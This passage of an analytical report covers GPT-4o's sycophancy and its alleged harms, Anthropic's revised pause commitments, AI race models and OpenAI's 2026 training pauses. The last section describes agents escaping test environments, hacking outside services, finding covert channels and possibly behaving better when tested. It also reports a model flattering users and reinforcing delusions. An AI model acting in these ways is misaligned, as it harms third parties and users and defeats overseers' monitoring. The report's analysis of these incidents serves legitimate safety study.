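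*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less forgiving account, based on interviews for The New York Times with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

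OpenAI, by contrast, says its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some of them were more concerned about tone and style. The difference matters because a company that recognises a fault and launches anyway comes closer to what Critch and Russell call "willful indifference". The employees spoke anonymously, but there were several of them, and OpenAI had a reason to describe the warning as vague. Even by OpenAI's own account, staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Testing for it was also feasible, since its rival Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

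OpenAI seems to have had little to lose by waiting. The previous version of GPT-4o was already in service, and in its accounts of the episode OpenAI mentions no deadline, shortage of money or rival's release that forced the launch. By delaying, the company would have given up an improvement in user approval and return visits that it could already see in its figures.

### Quick signals and slow harms

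OpenAI had started tracking such figures closely only two years earlier. In early 2023 it hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the decision was controversial at the time. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI's defence is that people come back to a product because it is useful. That is often true, but a return visit looks the same in the data whether the person found the answer useful or has become dependent on the chatbot.

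An A/B test can detect a rise in use much more easily than a rise in rare harms. Suppose OpenAI compares 100,000 users of a new version with 100,000 others, and about half of each group normally returns on a given day. Chance alone would make the groups differ by about 0.2 percentage points, so a rise of 1 point would stand out within a day. Suppose the new version also increases the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week by a tenth. OpenAI later put that share at about 0.07 per cent, so one group would have 77 such users and the other 70, while chance alone produces differences of about 12. A reliable test would need more than 2.5 million people in each group. Yet across 500 million users, the same increase would mean 35,000 more people showing these signs every week.

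In April 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but had not begun to look for signs of self-harm or distress. Even a company that looks for these signs will find it hard to tell whether its model caused a particular case, because a user who has a breakdown after weeks of conversation might have had one anyway.

Small risks per person can add up to a large expected loss. If a faulty update raised each user's chance of dying by 1 in 50 million, no tester could notice the increase, but among 500 million users it would mean ten expected deaths, or a loss of $100 million at the usual value of a statistical life.

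OpenAI also had some reason to doubt that more use meant a better product. It and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reported the link between heavy use and loneliness the month before the update. The correlation does not show that ChatGPT made people lonely, since lonely people may use it more.

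### A quick withdrawal and a partial repair

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version. This took about 24 hours, which is faster than most harmful products can be taken off the market.

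OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was the late-March update, known as GG, which was also too agreeable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to the two reporters, the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI thus accepted some continuing sycophancy to keep those gains.

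The two reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. This count cannot show how many of these crises the model caused, and it surely misses others that no journalist heard about.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It would announce small updates and list their known limitations, which it had not done in April.

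The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but he compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* also calls the first explanation "paper thin", and adds that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions long before the April update made the problem worse. If so, better checks on each new update address only part of the problem, because an update can pass by being no worse than the version it replaces.

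### What the October 2025 figures count

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. The table converts the estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by then. The last column shows how much less often an updated GPT-5 gave answers that clinicians judged undesirable in difficult conversations than its predecessor, GPT-4o.

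| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Fall in undesirable answers, GPT-4o to updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

These figures count signs in conversations and do not measure harm caused by the model. People in distress use ChatGPT as they use other services, and some of them may have got help from it. The estimates also date from after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, so they do not measure the damage done by the April update. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* puts the number of people affected at about three million a week, apparently by adding the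 three rows, although some people appear in more than one.

Rare conditions are also hard to detect accurately, as OpenAI points out. If 500 of a million users were in a psychotic or manic crisis, a detector that caught 400 of them and wrongly flagged just 300 of the other 999,500 would report 700 cases, or 0.07 per cent of users. Three in seven of those cases would be false alarms. But mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the danger, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking.

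The evidence that GPT-5 is safer than GPT-4o is firmer than the evidence on how many people GPT-4o harmed. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the campaign group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's own comparison used more than 1,800 answers, and the clinicians who rated them agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Undesirable answers fell by 39 per cent, so about six in ten remained. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the failure rate in ordinary use is much lower.

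### Removing the model, and bringing it back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours because paying customers asked it to. The company later explained that some subscribers wanted more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

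Users' complaints pushed OpenAI towards a safer model in April and away from one in August. Complaints are a poor guide to risk because people who miss a chatbot know what they have lost, and many of them pay for it, whereas most of the people an agreeable model might harm do not know they are at risk. Some of the users attached to the model may have been at risk too, but their loss was real, and removing a system abruptly can distress people who depend on it.

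OpenAI next tried to limit the danger while keeping GPT-4o. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering, would handle sensitive conversations. Turley said in a statement reproduced by Willison that the system switched models one message at a time when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. Users keep their preferred model for everything else, but this approach works only if the system detects the danger, which may build up over weeks.

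OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January 2026. By then the company had made newer models warmer and let users choose a tone, and OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still picked GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. TechRadar's *OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again* describes another round of protest, but this time OpenAI went ahead and retired the model on 13 February. The retirement applied only to ChatGPT, so outside developers could still build products on GPT-4o.

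### Growth targets during the repair

The business pressure continued while OpenAI was making ChatGPT safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, citing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

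A growth target does not prove that OpenAI sacrificed safety. The company published its distress figures that same month, and added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for new models. Some safeguards may also have no effect on popularity. When OpenAI later tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT notice a risk that emerges over a conversation, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without them.

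The target shows that the pressure behind the April launch had not gone away. OpenAI had promised to let testers' doubts stop a launch even when the numbers looked good, but its product staff still had a few weeks to reach a usage target. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from chatbots trained to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she had tested an earlier model's answers about suicide and eating disorders, and some of them had alarmed her.

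### The lawsuits

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts. Adam began discussing suicide with it in March, before the April update, so their case concerns GPT-4o more broadly than that update. OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that his death was at least partly due to his own "misuse" of ChatGPT. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations.

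In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought a dozen such cases together. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs all claim ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and caused psychological harm, partly by reinforcing delusions.

A later suit concerns the months after OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, the day before the model's retirement. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that her parents sued in October, alleging that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. According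 to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family argues that OpenAI could have banned advice on prescriptions outright, because its rules already include a ban on reproducing copyrighted text that users cannot override. The claims are unproven, but if the parents are right, restoring the model harmed someone who had no reason to think its agreeableness was dangerous.

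State governments have made the broadest claims. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to make them dependent. Oregon sued for 2 billion dollars in November (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*). The published evidence supports the narrower conclusion that OpenAI rewarded approval and return visits and got a model that flattered people, but it does not establish that the company wanted them to become dependent.

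Lawsuits can eventually make a company pay for harms that its usage figures missed. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the states sued after Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. But the first state suit came more than a year after the April launch, while the A/B test results were available before the launch.

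## Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, and the argument from rivals

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let a behaviour problem stop a launch. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had made a broader promise in September 2023 to stop training or hold back a more capable model if its safety measures were not ready for it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with one that depends on what its competitors do. It argued that a careful company that stops alone may leave the world in more danger than if it had carried on.

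### How the promise changed

Anthropic (2023) made the original promise to pause in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The rules borrowed from biosafety, where laboratories that handle more dangerous germs need stricter precautions. Each "AI Safety Level" paired a *capability threshold*, meaning something dangerous that a model is able to do, with the safeguards the company needed once a model reached it. Level 3 included models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Before training one, Anthropic needed security strong enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it. Before releasing one, the company had to have experts try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from it.

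Anthropic would test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that includes improvements in method. It would set the tests to trigger somewhat below the real danger point, so that training could stop in time. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

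The 2023 rules made almost no allowance for rivals. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic ruled that it could not relax a safety level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous. The fact that other models posed such a danger, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

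By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a footnote had widened the exception. If any competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

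Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a *highly capable* model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

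| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If a close rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | pause training or delay release | no change, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | use equivalent interim measures, or else withdraw the model and pause training | may lower the safeguards, while admitting the risk and seeking regulation |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | delay if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals are demonstrably safe | no promise to delay |

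The bottom right-hand cell matters most. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, or when Anthropic cannot tell how close or careful its competitors are. The company concedes that it will often lack this information. It does not say how many months make a lead "significant".

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with plans to publish safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has withheld important parts of it. This gives outsiders more information than before, but the company is no longer obliged to stop when rivals are close, whatever its tests show.

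Anthropic made the change as its models were approaching one of the old thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks earlier, it had said that its newest model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to show that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't show that the threshold caused the rewrite.

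People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for the research organisation GovAI, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not in place before the next level was reached. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who takes significant responsibility for the change replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The insider accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was to blame for it. A commenter on the post quoted an earlier essay on such policies, which said developers would delay "if needed", and thought it would be strange if that had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

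### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

Anthropic's 2025 footnote said that the company adds little to a large risk that others are already creating. Its 2026 policy, Version 3.0, makes the stronger claim that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

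The stronger claim can be written as a break-even test. Suppose the danger comes when someone first builds a system of a certain ability. Let $c$ be the chance of disaster if the careful developer gets there first without pausing, $c'$ the lower chance if it pauses to do more safety work and still gets there first, and $r$ the chance if a rival does. If the pause lets the rival overtake with probability $\sigma$, the risk after pausing is $(1-\sigma)c' + \sigma r$. That is lower than $c$ when

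$$\sigma < \frac{c-c'}{r-c'}$$

Suppose pausing would cut the careful developer's own risk from 2 to 1 per cent. If the rival's risk is 3 per cent, the pause lowers the overall risk unless the rival is more likely than not to overtake. If the rival's risk is 10 per cent, the pause raises the overall risk once the chance of being overtaken exceeds 11 per cent. If the rival's risk is 2 per cent, the same as the developer's without a pause, pausing helps unless the rival is certain to overtake.

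The case against a lone pause therefore holds only if the rival is much more dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it matters who builds AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of dice with fixed odds and says the risk depends heavily on its builders' choices. But every leading company can say its competitors are the careless ones, and they cannot all be right. The company making the estimate also profits from a high value of $r$. OpenAI's launch of the flattering GPT-4o shows that a competitor can ignore its testers, but it is weak evidence of how that competitor would handle a system that might kill millions.

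The longer a company pauses, the easier it is for a rival to overtake it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei as saying that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Those gaps make a year's pause by one company look futile if no rival does the same, but they leave time for a pause of several weeks.

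Anthropic adds that a developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research and to advance the public benefit. In 2023 it had expected to spend a pause working on safety while customers kept using its existing models. The newer view has some merit, because studying an older model is probably less useful than studying the newest, and a company with falling revenue can afford less research. The only market evidence favours pausing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced a delay in November. Investors evidently did not expect a short delay to ruin the company, although its share price is weak evidence about its influence over governments or the effects of a longer pause.

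The break-even test also assumes that only the first system of its kind is dangerous. If a rival's later model carries its own risk whatever Anthropic does, a pause still removes the risk from Anthropic's model. To justify continuing, getting there first would have to bring some further benefit, such as tools that protect against the rival's model or the standing to persuade a government to regulate it.

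### When racing is rational

The argument so far assumes that the rival carries on whatever the careful developer does. The rival may instead respond to the careful developer's choice, and economists have studied this with models of races. In a simple example, two equal companies are each worth $1,000 billion if both pause until their systems are safe. If only one goes ahead, it takes customers from the other, so it is worth $1,400 billion and the other $600 billion. If either or both go ahead, there is also some chance of a disaster that leaves both worth nothing. The table gives the average value of one of the companies, in billions of dollars.

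| | Rival pauses | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 1,000 | 540 at a 10% risk, 360 at 40% |
| Company goes ahead | 1,260 at a 10% risk, 840 at 40% | 900 at a 10% risk, 600 at 40% |

At a 10 per cent risk, going ahead pays better whatever the rival does, so both companies go ahead and each ends up with 900 instead of 1,000. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Jones described. At 40 per cent, a company does better by pausing if it expects its rival to pause, because 1,000 is more than 840, but it still does better by going ahead if it expects its rival to go ahead. It is then stable for both to pause or for both to go ahead, and which happens depends on what each expects of the other. Pausing together becomes stable at a risk of about 29 per cent, where 1,400 multiplied by the chance of survival falls to 1,000. The threshold is so high because the companies count only their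 own money.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known early model of an AI race. Each team chooses how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, and the team furthest ahead after this slowdown wins. If the winner does a share $s$ of the full safety work, the chance of disaster is $1-s$. *Enmity*, $e$, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where a rival's safe victory is as good as the team's own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

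When two teams know each other's position, the leader's level of safety, $s$, depends on its lead and on the enmity between the teams, $e$. Let $\Delta$ be the lead as a fraction of the delay that full safety would cause. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$. It values winning that way at about $s-\Delta$ and losing to the leader at $s(1-e)$, so it will accept losing only if $s$ is at most $\Delta/e$. The leader therefore does no more safety work than that. If full safety takes a year and the leader is three months ahead, $\Delta$ is 0.25. The leader then does half the safety work if enmity is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If enmity is 1, the chance is 75 per cent. With this lead, full safety is rational only when enmity is 0.25 or lower.

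In this model, a lead lets a team take more care over safety, which is also the idea behind Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger can grow with more teams and more enmity between them. It also grew when the teams knew more about one another's abilities.

The teams in that model choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies watch each other over time, and each keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good. The chance of disaster depends on the more advanced company's technology, and the danger comes from developing it, not from using it. A company continues as long as further progress raises its future profits, in percentage terms, faster than it adds to the risk of losing them all.

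If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the point where neither would want to continue even if the other had stopped. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and copy the pause, because the rival would gain nothing by continuing alone. That may still be far too late for everyone else. If a month's progress adds 3 per cent to a company's future profits, the company will accept a risk of disaster of up to 3 per cent a month, or about 30 per cent over a year.

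The result weakens when companies learn of each other's decisions late. If the delay is long enough, both may go on until disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider conditions where both companies would already prefer to stop together, but each is unsure whether its rival is sane enough ever to stop. If trust is low, the companies race until disaster strikes, but if it is high, two sane companies almost never race for ever. At levels of trust in between, either can happen, and somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each company loses less by waiting until it has seen the other stop.

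Tan (2025, revised 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In his model the race has already begun, the winner takes almost everything, and a disaster ruins both players equally, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision whether to wait. The same is true in the right-hand column of the table, where the chance of survival multiplies both figures and going ahead is better at any risk short of certain disaster. Tan calls the range of conditions in which players launch a system despite an expected loss the "suicide region". It widens as the disaster gets worse, because a worse disaster increases the loss without making anyone more willing to wait.

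Tan contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. He explains that they study players who have not yet started racing, while his own players take a rival's acceleration as given. They consider both columns of the table, while Tan in effect uses only the right-hand one. His result also requires a disaster to be equally likely whether or not one company waits. If a lone pause lowered the risk from 40 to 30 per cent, the company would still be worse off, with 420 instead of 600. But in the example of a disaster that kills 1 million people, the lower risk would be worth 1 trillion dollars to the public, so a company that wanted to protect the public would pause.

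The two papers also suggest that Anthropic's remaining promises would affect rivals differently. The promise that lapses if Anthropic loses its lead gives a rival no reason to slow down, since catching up releases Anthropic from it. The promise to match careful competitors is closer to the behaviour that lets the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model stop together, because each side's caution gives the other a reason to be cautious.

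### What AI models do in the same dilemmas

People who face such choices may ask an AI model for advice, or eventually let one decide. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios to see what they would choose. The researchers began with 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to pick out 604 that involved several parties whose choices affected one another, to write scenarios that fitted six standard two-player games, and to discard the poor ones. As a check, two people sorted 30 scenarios into the six games from the text alone, and agreed on 26.

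In one scenario, a defence minister and a rival state must each decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. Across all the scenarios, the models failed 39 per cent of the time to choose the action that was best for both sides together.

The payoff table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma at a 10 per cent risk, and at 40 per cent it resembles a *stag hunt*, in which cooperating is best if the other side does too. The figures show how often some of the models chose the jointly best action.

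| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Game theory recommends going ahead in the prisoner's dilemma to a player who cares only about its own side, so a low score there is not a mistake in reasoning. The stag hunt results are more worrying for a joint pause, because the models chose restraint little more than half the time even though mutual restraint is stable and best for both sides. The models made each choice once, from a written story and without talking to the other side, so the scores may not predict how they would behave in a long negotiation. Changing the rules of the games improved outcomes by up to 31 per cent, and bringing in a mediator helped most.

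### Slowing down together

The heads of two leading companies have said they would like a joint pause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support one if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so". They also quote Amodei's answer, that he would prefer a joint pause but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic called for the option of slowing down together with its rivals.

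One objection is that a company that will stop only if everyone stops may never have to, since one rival that continues releases it from its promise. If all the developers make the same promise, they can all keep it while the race continues. Waiting for each other can prolong a race even between companies that eventually stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when news travels fairly fast, each company prefers to stop second and leaves the race only after confirming that the other has stopped. Under the current policy, Anthropic also decides for itself whether its conditions are met. Its promise would be easier to test if the policy named the competitors that count, the evidence that would show they had stopped, and how long Anthropic would wait for them.

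Anthropic replies in part with the argument it gave for version 3.0, that an unconditional promise could hand the lead to whichever developer takes the least care. A developer that reasons this way treats its rival's progress as a fixed deadline. If Anthropic judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high and goes ahead partly because others would anyway, it has committed to publishing a comparison with its competitors and reporting what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve. Anthropic can still use the argument, but these requirements make it harder to do so quietly.

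In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it. Later that year it used that freedom to delay a release and a training run. Its promise to match careful competitors has not been tested in this way, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A rival trying to predict whether Anthropic would match its pause learns little from a statement that Anthropic is free to pause.

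## OpenAI's training pauses and cancelled release, July to October 2026

Anthropic argued that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. OpenAI paused training alone twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, after its systems had broken out of their restrictions, and also cancelled a model it had planned to sell. For each pause, it had to decide how much work to stop, how long to wait, and what evidence would be enough to resume.

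### The first pause

In July 2026, AI *agents* (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke out of an OpenAI test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also got into four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The owners of these services had no part in the test.

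In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It later said that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the attack. It had left them off because it expected the test environment to contain the agents.

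OpenAI was also worried about Astra, the model it was about to release. On 7 August the company told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under OpenAI's rules, a critical model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rules required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, so this part of the slowdown fulfilled a commitment it had made before the attack.

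Most of the work that OpenAI stopped was *reinforcement learning*, a late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeed. Models often run code and use tools at this stage, so they can do damage long before release.

| Work | How long it stopped |
|---|---|
| Running top models on research computers with code or internet tools | OpenAI stopped it at once, then restarted it case by case under new controls |
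| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | two weeks, then smaller runs under stricter controls |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | still on hold on 1 September |

The larger runs were for later versions of Astra, so holding them back affected future products more than the one OpenAI was about to sell. The company also moved its safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems first, so the pause delayed less of that work.

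OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no sum. It said the new monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company needs that extra computing power for as long as it monitors its models, so over a year the monitoring may well cost more than the two-week pause.

The restart came after OpenAI had put new security requirements in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a test based on the July attack. The test gives a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

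How much a score of zero shows depends on the number of tests. If 1,000 tests produce no attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Among 1,000 agents working at once, that would mean about three attempts. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and OpenAI lists this as something developers should track.

Anthropic, OpenAI's nearest rival, did not join the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares publicly. In the simple race model, a company that cares only about money goes ahead when its rival does, whereas OpenAI paused. But the pause lasted two weeks, a small part of a lead measured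 in months, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if stopping meant losing its position.

### The second pause

Despite the August repairs, a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had meant to block that access. It stopped the model's training run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

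Reports differ on the date of the breach. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right, because OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to its statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

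The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* links the pause to reports that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites. Those reports added to the pressure, but OpenAI attributes the pause to the September breach.

OpenAI spent much of the pause using teams of AI agents to try to break out of its own training environment. The tests used a vast amount of computing power, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. After July, OpenAI had cut most of the environment's outside connections but kept a few for purposes such as logging. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of those that remained. They also found ways to pass messages between environments that were supposed to be separate.

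OpenAI fixed the faults, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and cut off internet access during frontier training. It published its account on 23 October. The internet restriction seems to impose little burden. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that, according to the company, training and most evaluation do not need the live internet, and that it built an offline collection of web pages for its agents to use. This raises the question of why OpenAI did not do this in August. Building such a collection takes time, and the need for it is clearer in hindsight, but the July attack had already shown that agents would use an open connection.

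Internet access is to stay off until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI has not said which safeguards would be enough. OpenAI supported restarting with a search that, according to the statement quoted by Asianet Newsable, found no way online that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from OpenAI's monitoring. Agents might still be able to find a harder route.

A company that searches for flaws can estimate how many it has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, and 10 of them are the same. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's flaws, which suggests that its 20 are about two-thirds of the total, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If only three flaws are the same, the estimated total is 100 and about 68 remain. The method assumes that the teams search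 independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are harder to find, the true total would be higher. Publishing such counts would let outsiders judge whether 11 days was long enough.

OpenAI has also shortened the time an escaped agent would have to do damage. In August it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff were then expected to stop the work unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. By late September it aimed to detect unusual behaviour within 15 minutes. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Detection is therefore the slowest step, and a fast shutdown doesn't help when the monitors miss the behaviour.

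### What outside reviewers found

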